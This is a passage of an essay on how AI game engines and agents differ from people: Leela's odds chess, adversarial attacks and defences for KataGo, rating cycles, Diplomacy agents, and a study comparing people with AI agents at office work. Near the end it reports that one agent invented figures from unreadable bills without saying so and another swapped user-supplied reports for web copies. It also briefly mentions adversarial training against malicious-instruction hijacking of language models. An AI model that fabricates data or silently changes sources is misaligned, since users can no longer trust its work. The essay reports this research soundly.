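If we treat the percentages as scores, search-contempt added about 160 Elo points at 800 nodes and almost 450 at 20,000. These figures come from games against only one opponent, and Joshi's table doesn't give that opponent's strength or the number of games. But the Leela programs also gained about 150 points against people online after adopting the method, so the improvement wasn't limited to that opponent.

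Freezing the replies too early is risky, because the engine may count on a mistake that no sensible opponent would make. The volunteers later divided the search between the two methods, so that some ordinary visits guard against blunders while others keep sampling the frozen replies. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, they also let the engine search more nodes once its position is no longer objectively lost. This fits the theory of equilibrium play, because once the engine has recovered to a draw, a mistake could make its position lost again.

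### Which explanation of Stockfish's failure was right?

The commenter lc had blamed Stockfish's losses to titotal on its assumption of perfect replies, while Gwern had put more weight on the fact that it hadn't been trained to play without a queen. Joshi's comparison comes close to testing lc's explanation on its own. At 800 nodes, both versions of Leela examined the same number of positions but modelled the opponent's replies differently. That change alone took the engine from winning about a third of its games to winning most of them.

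Results with contempt had already suggested the same thing. Some ordinary networks played well enough with it that the volunteers offered rook and queen odds before anyone had trained a network for those odds. So a missing queen didn't make the positions too strange for a network to handle.

But Gwern was right that unfamiliar positions cause trouble too. Leela Chess Zero reported that the ordinary networks that played badly with several pieces gone had the most trouble when bishops were missing. They seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still on the board, and overlooked the pawn weaknesses that their absence created. A better model of the opponent can't correct this kind of error, because the engine is misjudging its own position. Changing the contempt setting didn't get around the problem either, since the best settings for large handicaps were close to those for a missing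 knight.

Odds training solved much of the problem and, according to Kaufman, produced much stronger play than contempt alone. We can't say how much of the improvement came from practice in the new positions and how much from practice against human-like opponents, because the training included both.

Some later evidence suggests that practice with the particular handicap matters. Kaufman values a queen at about 8 pawns at the start of the game and a rook at about 4, so playing without a queen should be about as hard as playing without two rooks. Yet Leela does much better without its queen than without both rooks. It has a network trained specially for playing without the queen, but in late 2025 it had none for playing without both rooks. However, the program that gives up a queen in return for a knight uses a network trained for rook odds, and it still beats most grandmasters in blitz.

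Both explanations therefore hold, but their relative importance depends on the handicap. In titotal's case, where only the queen was missing, the assumption of perfect replies probably explains much of the engine's poor play. When several pieces are missing, an untrained network's misjudgements matter more.

Only part of what Leela learned is specific to people. In a discussion of Leela's matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one player suggested that its tricky style would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, disagreed. He argued that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. He thought the odds programs were clearly better than normal engines at playing from behind, even against traditional engines, though by a smaller margin than against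 human-like ones.

General strength still matters. When the volunteers moved the queen-odds program to a larger network in December 2025, it gained about 50 Elo points in tests against other programs.

### Results against strong players

The main results against named players and at organized events cover four handicaps. Leela played the Jerusalem games against 17 different people.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time limit | Score, Leela first |
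|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60+30 | 3½–4½ |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3+2 | 8½–½ |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3+2 | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Queen, for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3+1 | 14–20 |
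| Queen | Levy Rozman, March 2025 | 5+3 | 2–3 |
| Queen | Jaan Ehlvest, July 2025 | 3+0 | 3–1 |

Earlier engines had struggled to give grandmasters a knight in slower games. According to Marcogio9, the best previous result in official matches at 15+10 was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses over three matches, which is a score of 33%. Leela scored 83% against Lenderman, with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. That match was unofficial and the opponents differed, so the scores aren't a controlled comparison, but on these results engines went from losing to grandmasters at this handicap to beating one easily.

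Benjamin was the first grandmaster to play Leela at knight odds with a classical time limit. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that the limit was an hour plus 30 seconds a move, but Leela moved almost instantly because volunteers had capped its search. Over eight games, Benjamin won the first two, lost one and drew five. The volunteers raised the cap from 20,000 to 30,000 nodes after the first day, and Leela outscored him 3–2 in the remaining games. Kaufman said in an exchange with Blass (*GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025) that the improvement could have been a coincidence.

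In blitz, the best players in the world had almost no chance at knight odds. Caruana, then second in the official rankings, lost 8½–½. Nakamura won his first game but lost most of the rest, including ten in a row. He still scored 12.5%, well above the 4% that top-50 players had scored in 80 earlier games against the same version of Leela, according to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*.

Nakamura later played the rook-odds program and, as Kaufman reported, was surprised to lose that match too, because he had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. He had White in eight of the 14 games, which increased his advantage, although Leela ran on somewhat better hardware than before. He also drew a bullet match at queen odds.

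The Jerusalem event on 29 November 2025 is the best evidence from slow games. Nineteen players met at a chess club and played Leela over the internet, mostly using real boards, with prize money to keep them serious and organizers present to prevent cheating. In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five, although it played up to 12 games at once at blitz speed on a home computer. The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela's score of 22 out of 31 corresponds to a performance rating of

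2166 + 400 × log10(22/9) ≈ 2321

This rating is above the 2300 that FIDE requires for its FIDE Master title. It may understate Leela's strength, because 12 of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players' ratings often lag behind their real strength.

Leela usually won these games through deep complications. The five human winners simplified into winning endgames, as titotal did, but each had to play almost perfectly to get there. Lichess scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's choices, and nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, while some players lost with 90–92%.

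The March 2026 challenge showed how few people could win at an even larger handicap in fast games. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games in which Leela gave its queen for a knight. With three minutes per player and no added time, Leela scored more than 86% over the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Xiong, who is rated over 2700 in blitz, had a losing score on his first day but eventually won by 20 to 14. The International Master Felix Xie came closest of the others, with 25 points to Leela's 32.

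When Leela plays without its queen, its results depend heavily on how much time the players have. Between November 2024 and late January 2025, it won 338 bullet games as White, drew 50 and lost 58 against opponents with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025) quotes Kaufman's account of Leela's four blitz games against Ehlvest, a 63-year-old grandmaster once ranked fifth in the world. Ehlvest blamed his defeat mainly on moving faster than he needed to. In another message quoted by Restrepo, Kaufman reported that Rozman, an International Master, won his short match against Leela at 5+3.

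### Time, selection and practice

Short time limits favour Leela, which needs only a second or two per move. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against players from the world's top 50, compared with 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem. Kaufman estimates that strong players play about 500 points worse in blitz than in classical chess, even without a handicap. Leela's gap at rook odds was nearly 600 points, which suggests that converting an advantage in a hurry is especially hard against an opponent that keeps the position complicated.

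The chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that bullet and blitz prove little because players make simple errors far too easily in them. Kaufman replied that few titled players would play long games for modest prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in slow games. He suggested subtracting several hundred points from Leela's blitz performance to estimate its strength at long time limits. He also conceded that at full queen odds a person usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

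However, in long games against Leela, only the human gets extra time. Joshi's results suggest that Leela would also benefit from more time, now that a longer search no longer ruins its odds play. The classical results may therefore understate how well it would play with as much time as its opponents.

Another reason casual online games are less reliable than organized matches is that they seem to overstate Leela's strength, according to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which graphed a large number of them. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, whereas those who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Some also copy Leela's fast play and so make more mistakes. A commenter added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts another game.

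People also improve with practice, and Leela doesn't learn about them between games. Xiong thought that playing bullet games against the queen-odds program had helped him win the challenge. Another player, with a blitz rating of about 2470, lost the first few games at queen odds and 5+3, then worked out how to play and passed a 50% score after about 70 games. Leela learned from a model of many people's play combined, but *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that it could in principle study an opponent's past games and target that person's habits.

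Leela can also lose points against weaker players because it is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the handicap. If the opening goes badly, it often accepts a draw by repeating moves, but playing on would be better against a weaker person, who would probably make mistakes later. In Jerusalem, its performance rating rose to 2417 against titled players, partly because they refused these early draws.

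One amateur found a way to use this caution. Pablo Restrepo, rated about 2080 on Lichess, played 14 blitz games against the rook-odds program, drawing five and losing nine. In two of the draws, he blocked the position with his pawns and then mostly moved his king back and forth between two squares, while Leela failed to find a way through in 85 and 125 moves. He never won, but the draws show that Leela's new method has weaknesses too.

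### What remains of titotal's conclusion

titotal concluded that for any level of intelligence there is some imbalance of resources too large to overcome. Nothing in Leela's record contradicts this. Kaufman estimates that in classical chess a player rated about 2400 can hold Leela to an even score at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 can do so at knight odds. At queen odds Kaufman, at the age of 78, generally loses to Leela in fast blitz but generally wins in slower games.

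What has changed is the size of the imbalance needed. titotal scored about 90% against Stockfish at queen odds, which implies a lead of 382 points. With titotal's slower Lichess rating of 1600, Stockfish performed at about 1600 − 382 = 1218. By late 2024 Leela Chess Zero put its queen-odds program between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. If we take the bottom of that range and assume that it refers to the same scale, titotal's expected score against Leela would have been

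1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) ≈ 9%

The conditions don't match exactly, and search-contempt has made Leela stronger since then. But differences between rating scales are too small to explain a tenfold fall in the expected score with the same queen missing. titotal measured how well one engine played without a queen, and another engine with a more suitable method played far better. This supports Gwern's warning that the original games gave only a lower bound.

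Leela's record also explains why titotal found two bishops so much more useful than a rook. The Leela project values a pair of bishops at 7 points and a rook at 4.6, instead of the usual 6 and 5, and Kaufman's later estimates are 7 and 4. He says the traditional values describe endgames, not the opening position. The amount of material titotal received therefore predicts the results better when each piece is given its measured opening value.

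The record suggests that people competing with an AI will leave too small a margin of safety if they measure it against a system that has never practised playing at a disadvantage. But Leela's volunteers had advantages that an AI competing with people might lack. They knew the handicap in advance, could rehearse it hundreds of thousands of times, and had opponents modelled on a huge collection of human games. Even then, they needed more than a year of trial and error to turn an engine with contempt into one with odds training and search-contempt.

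Volunteers using home computers and some rented machines have trained Leela, a chess engine that most people can't reliably beat in fast games even when it starts without its queen. This contradicts a guess made in an online debate about AI safety, that people would still reliably beat an engine at queen odds even if someone spent trillions of dollars training it. The guess may remain true of masters with plenty of time, because starting without a queen loses against good enough play, however the engine is trained. Leela's developers found that an extra queen wasn't enough for a significant share of ordinary players, and they now also offer games in which Leela starts without its queen and both rooks.

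## Can a stronger player lose to a weaker one that has the right method?

In handicap chess, an engine needs a suitable method to make up for its missing pieces, but Go provides a test without a handicap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that plays far better than any human, but the attacker itself lost to a novice.

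### Training a program against one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from the games. The attacker started with a random network. It learned only from its own moves, not KataGo's, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't look at the weights inside it.

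In ordinary self-play, a program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies. The attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it had a much more exact model of its opponent than Leela's odds programs have of the people they play.

The attacker would have learned little by losing every game, so the researchers first had it play early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and eventually they let KataGo search further ahead.

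The first attack exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers stopped the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass early. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a different attack.

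A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's stones join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often doesn't drop until one move before the capture.

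The attacker's training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With search, the original KataGo lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

More search helped KataGo in some positions. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But an attacker trained against deeper search set traps that took longer to complete. In five positions from such games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

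### Why novices beat the attacker

One of the paper's authors, a Go novice, beat the attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games on the Go server KGS, where it ranked at around 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

The attacker plays poor moves from the start and lets its opponent take most of the board, so it loses if it fails to capture the ring. People can see that the ring is in danger and save it with an easy move. A Go expert on the team thought someone who had played for only a few months might find that move.

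In these games the attacker used KataGo's network to predict people's moves, so it might have done better with a model of human players. Wang and colleagues doubted that such a model would have helped much, because the attack didn't work well even against some other versions of KataGo.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble judging groups that loop around and connect to themselves. Such groups are normally very rare, so KataGo would have had little practice with them in self-play. The third view predicts this kind of gap.

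The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and novices beat the attacker. Results that form a cycle like this are non-transitive.

### A person using the same method

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest available on KGS. He still won when he gave the bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent practically every time.

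The bot was the stronger player by the usual measures, and its nine extra stones also gave it far more resources. Pelrine couldn't have predicted most of its moves, but he could predict one kind of mistake and plan his game around it.

Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a Go program with a separately trained network, with Leela Zero searching 100,000 visits per move. The automated attacker, which chose its moves as if its opponent would reply like KataGo, won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another program, ELF OpenGo. A person could evidently apply the general idea to new opponents better than the program that discovered it.

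The method was hard to find, though. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Finding it took the equivalent of about 2,200 days of computing on one high-end graphics processor. Pelrine also faced an opponent that didn't learn between games, so the same method could work repeatedly.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

Amateurs can learn to avoid the trap after a short explanation, so one might expect a superhuman program to learn to avoid it easily too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program.

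KataGo's developers had already begun the simplest defence in December 2022, when they started 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring under attack. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker, but it lost to attackers trained against the updated version. One of them used a new attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position.

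For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, but not the one trained after its last round of defence.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results. Wu had suggested that this might explain KataGo's trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top humans with enough search, but a retrained attacker also beat it by surrounding rings.

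| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
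| Nine rounds | New ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is already superhuman at about 64 visits, so every program in the table ordinarily beats even the best humans, except the transformer, which plays about as well as they do.

The defences partly worked. The original attacker won 72% of games at ten million visits, whereas the new attacker against the nine-round version won almost no games at 4,096. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring that changed its size or the stones inside it. People find all these variations about equally easy to handle. KataGo seems to have learned to recognize particular rings without learning the general rule.

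### Why one rating can't describe a cycle

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues explain what a rating leaves out. The calculation is easiest in log-odds. If a player wins with probability p, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

Under the Elo formula, a player's log-odds of winning equal their rating minus their opponent's, with ratings measured in units of about 174 Elo points. Log-odds of 0 mean an even match, and log-odds of +1 mean a 73% chance of winning.

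Suppose A's log-odds of beating B are +1, and B's log-odds of beating C are also +1. If ratings could describe all three players, A's log-odds of beating C would have to be +2, an 88% chance of winning. But suppose A's method works badly against C, and the true log-odds are −0.5.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.17 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
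| C | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.17 |

Balduzzi and colleagues show that an Elo rating is essentially the average of a player's row. The ratings of A and C differ by 0.33, so they predict that A beats C with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.33)) ≈ 58%

The true probability is 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 38%. (Ordinary Elo calculations match each player's total score instead of averaging log-odds, and would predict 57% here.) More games wouldn't correct the mistake, because the ratings already summarize the results as well as single numbers can.

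The prediction also depends on who else plays. If ten copies of B entered, A's average would rise to +0.79 and C's would fall to −0.79. The ratings would then predict that A beats C 83% of the time, even though A and C had not changed.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among three Go programs, in which each program usually beat one of the others and lost to the other. A version of AlphaGo that used its value network, which forecasts results, won 70% of its games against a version that used its policy network, which proposes moves. The policy version beat Zen every time, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

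Their remedy gives each player i two extra numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, in addition to a rating rᵢ. The predicted log-odds of i beating j are

rᵢ − rⱼ + (xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ)

The part in brackets can be positive for A against B, B against C and C against A, which no set of ratings can represent. This formula correctly predicted the winner in all three pairings of Go programs. But it can describe a cycle only after the players have met. Before anyone trained an attacker against KataGo, past results would not have revealed the weakness. A rating based on the attacker's games against people would have implied that it had practically no chance against KataGo.

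*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) makes the milder criticism that results in real-world games are transitive but not additive. If A's log-odds against C were +0.5 instead of −0.5, ratings would still give the wrong probabilities, but A would clearly be the best player and C the worst. This may well be true of most players in most games. The attacker against KataGo is an exception that researchers found by deliberately searching for one.

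### Whether cycles shrink as players improve

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that cycles matter less among very strong players. The paper arranges every possible strategy in a game by skill, with the strongest at the top, and the width at each level shows how much cycling there is. On its hypothesis, the shape is widest in the middle and narrows towards both ends, like a spinning top.

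The middle can be extremely wide, meaning that it can contain very long cycles of strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In Go, two players could use their first moves as a code, each placing stones on its own half of the board to announce its strategy. They could then consult a table that lists who should beat whom, and the designated loser could lose on purpose. The table can contain any cycle, and Go has room for enough codes to create one with at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody would play like this, but it proves that the rules of Go allow cycles this long.

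The narrowing at the top is a hypothesis. To test it, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 programs per game for games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board, and had them play each other. The results had the predicted shape, and later studies found the same shape in games between people. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) grouped chess players by rating, and *JiangJun* (2023) used more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, in which cycles were strongest at middle ratings.

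These tests would probably have missed an attacker like the one that beat KataGo, because none of the players in them had trained for thousands of processor-days to beat one particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues mostly created their programs by varying how far standard search methods looked ahead, and people in rated games usually try to play well in general.

In the simplest version of the hypothesis, every strategy at a higher level beats every strategy at a lower one. The Go result refutes this version if the attacker's level is that of a novice. Czarnecki and colleagues also give a looser version, in which each level as a whole does better than the levels below it, but an individual strong strategy can lose to a weak one.

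A perfect player can't be part of a cycle, because no opponent can beat it on average in a fair game. The Go results suggest that a program can be far better than every human and still be a long way from perfect.

### Games with more than two players

KataGo is vulnerable because its play falls short of an equilibrium strategy. In games with more than two players, even a program that played an equilibrium perfectly could do badly, because equilibrium play no longer guarantees against losing.

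Suppose two allies must each choose to attack in the north or the south, and succeed only if they choose the same place. Both always going north is an equilibrium, and so is both always going south. A player who learned to go south with allies who did the same will fail with an ally who learned to go north, although neither has made a mistake by the standards of its own group.

Self-play can teach such habits by accident. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes an agent that couldn't see its partner's position and had learned to act as if the two would move around each other clockwise. It scored 240 with a copy of itself, but 4.6 with an agent trained to exploit its weaknesses.

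The board game Diplomacy has many conventions of this kind. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. Researchers often use a version without conversation, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Seven equally good players would average 1/7, or 14.3%.

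*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. The paper compared it with SearchBot, an agent from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) that had learned from human games. Each agent was tested by placing one copy of it among six copies of the other.

| One agent | Its six opponents | Average score |
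|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored less than an equal share when it played among agents with human habits, and SearchBot did far worse among copies of DORA. Which one is stronger therefore depends on who else is playing. Versions of DORA from two separate training runs also did poorly when placed among copies of each other, so random differences in training were enough to produce incompatible conventions.

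The last two rows suggest that the starting point matters too. An agent trained by self-play that began from human games did very well among human-like players and very badly among copies of DORA. But DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a weaker imitator of human players, so it didn't do badly with every agent that had learned from people.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA for a two-player version of the game, where the equilibrium guarantee does apply. It won 87% of 26 games against top human players. Yet an agent trained to exploit it won 90.5% of its games against DORA, much as the attacker beat KataGo. DORA's approximation to an equilibrium was therefore imperfect in the two-player game, and its conventions were also unlike people's in the full game.

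### Staying close to human play

An early Diplomacy study, *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), found that an agent learned from human games to support other players' units, but seemed to get worse at this when it trained further by self-play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) offered a way to keep such habits by penalizing an agent for departing from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues built this penalty into self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022).

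Let τ(a) be the probability that a model of human players gives to an action a, and Q(a) the average score the agent expects from it. After a long enough calculation, the agent chooses a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rarer action would raise the expected score from 0.20 to 0.30. With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses the rarer action about 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it does so more than 99.9% of the time, because the gain in score outweighs the penalty for departing from what people usually do.

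The resulting agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as having a range of λ values, with some playing very much like humans and others playing more for the score. Its own λ is small, so it plays mainly for the score while taking into account how humans are likely to play.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one AI agent, and the people didn't know which player was the AI. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd.

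Each agent played only 50 games, so the margins of error are wide, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best human players. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than the margins of error. The two used similar self-play methods, and the main difference was that Diplodocus stayed close to a model of human play.

Predicting and exploiting human habits wasn't enough alone. Another agent, trained only to do as well as possible against imitations of human players, scored 23% in the tournament, which isn't clearly worse than Diplodocus. But in games among a range of AI agents it scored 18%, compared with 29% and 28% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues think it relied too much on blunders that the imitations made more often than real people do.

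### Would better training remove these weaknesses?

Yudkowsky's argument about efficiency suggests that weaknesses like KataGo's should disappear as an agent becomes more capable, and crude ones do. Wang and colleagues tried simple attacks such as playing random moves or filling in the edge of the board. A version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to both when it played without search. The fully trained version was much harder to beat this way, and a search of only four visits stopped nearly all the simple attacks.

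The ring attack still worked after the same improvements, so greater strength in ordinary games doesn't remove every weakness. In self-play, KataGo trains against copies of itself. A copy with the same weakness doesn't play to surround a ring of stones, so KataGo doesn't learn to defend against the attack.

A more promising reply is to train against more varied opponents. In support, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a program trains against a group of strategies that covers all the styles at one level, anything that beats the whole group belongs to a higher level. In their experiments, training with small groups cycled without making progress. Once a group exceeded a critical size, training reached the best strategies in almost every game that people play.

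Diplodocus also supports this reply, since its training included human-like play that was absent from DORA's. *GPT-Red* (2026) adds evidence from language models, which were trained against an attacker that learned alongside them and tried to hijack them with malicious instructions. The models became steadily more resistant to attacks that weren't in their training.

It is hard to know whether the training has been varied enough. The attackers in *GPT-Red* tended to settle on a narrow range of tricks, and in the Go arms race every attacker used some kind of ring. *Position* (2025), a paper on machine-learning security, describes the same pattern more widely, as defences designed for specific attacks usually fail against other kinds. Results against known attacks can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is. A Go network that mixes convolutions with a transformer reduced the original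 ring attacker's success from 70% to 24%, according to *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), but Tseng and colleagues had to train new attackers to find out how weak their own defences were.

The computing power required may eventually favour the defender. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and in their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them. They suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might let a program train against enough of them to become safe. Wang and colleagues likewise thought that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo take too much computing power to be practical.

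On current evidence, varied training makes such weaknesses harder to find but does not remove them. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested, from May 2024, lost to a new attacker trained with 9% as much compute as the network. They left for future work a defence in which the program keeps learning while its opponents search for a weakness. Every program they tested stayed the same while an attacker practised against it, and an AI that could learn from its first few losses would be harder to beat again.

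## Do AI systems trained on human work go about tasks as humans do?

Diplodocus did well among people because its training kept it close to human play. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start out even closer to human behavior. Developers first train them to predict the next word in a huge amount of mostly human writing. This is a form of imitation learning, so one might expect the models to learn human methods, as Maia did from human chess games.

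Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and each success makes it more likely to do the same again. A program that checks answers to mathematics problems gives a correct answer the same credit whether the method was strange or familiar. This stage resembles self-play, which led AlphaGo Zero away from human moves, so it might also lead language models away from human methods. Finished models have gone through both stages, so comparing them with people shows only the combined effect.

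### Office work by people and agents

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and AI agents doing the same 16 computer tasks, such as checking attendance data and designing a logo. The tasks drew on five skills that matter in 287 American occupations. The researchers hired three professionals for each task, 48 in all, and let them use any software. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands running on different language models.

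Clicks and keystrokes are too detailed to compare directly, because the average human recording still contained almost a thousand actions after cleaning. The researchers therefore split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model merged neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose and labelled each step with its goal. Another pass matched the human steps with the agents', and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

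People and agents took much the same broad steps. They shared 83.0% of these steps, and the shared steps came in the same order 99.8% of the time. They differed more in how they carried out each step. The agents used programming tools 93.8% of the time, even to make slides and graphics, while people mostly used visual tools such as Excel and PowerPoint. The agents' detailed steps matched those of people who also wrote programs 34.9% of the time, but matched those of people who didn't only 7.1% of the time.

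Training is one likely reason agents write programs to do their work, because language models learn from a great deal of code and may edit symbols better than pictures. Tools matter too, and Wang, Shao and colleagues note that two workers who use the same tool tend to work alike. An agent that acts by producing text can write a program as easily as a sentence, so programming may be the best method for it, as dragging shapes around a screen is for many people.

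On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39. These savings don't include the cost of checking the agents' work. That work was often poor, with success rates 32.5–49.5% lower than people's.

Some of the failures were unlike those of an honest but unskilled worker. One agent couldn't read the figures in photographed bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble with company reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for other copies instead. The researchers suggest that training may encourage agents to make things up if it rewards them for delivering a file but doesn't check what is in it.

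When the researchers gave the agent that had invented the bills a description of how a person had done the task, it read the bills one at a time, collected the figures and completed the spreadsheet correctly. The agent was capable of a better method than the one it had chosen, just as Maia-2 had the knowledge behind moves it didn't play. The language models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes, so the success rates are less informative today than the differences in how agents and people work.

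### Rock-paper-scissors against predictable opponents

Games allow a closer comparison because people and models can face the same opponent. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used records of 411 people playing 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs with exploitable habits. Four language models played the same 15 programs under nearly the same instructions. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

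To describe each player's method, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a computer program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve started from a program that chose each move at random. A program scored higher if it predicted the player's next moves more accurately and if it was easier to understand. The researchers then picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one. They did this separately for people and for each model.

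All the chosen programs record which moves have worked and predict what the opponent will do next. They differ in how much they store about the opponent. The programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, count only how often the opponent has played each move. Those for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also track which move tends to follow which, and the one for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 keeps an even larger table.

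Suppose an opponent usually plays paper after rock, scissors after paper, and rock after scissors. Over a long game it plays each move about a third of the time, so the simple count reveals nothing. A player who tracks which move follows which can predict the next one. If the opponent keeps to the pattern 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two moves, this player can average

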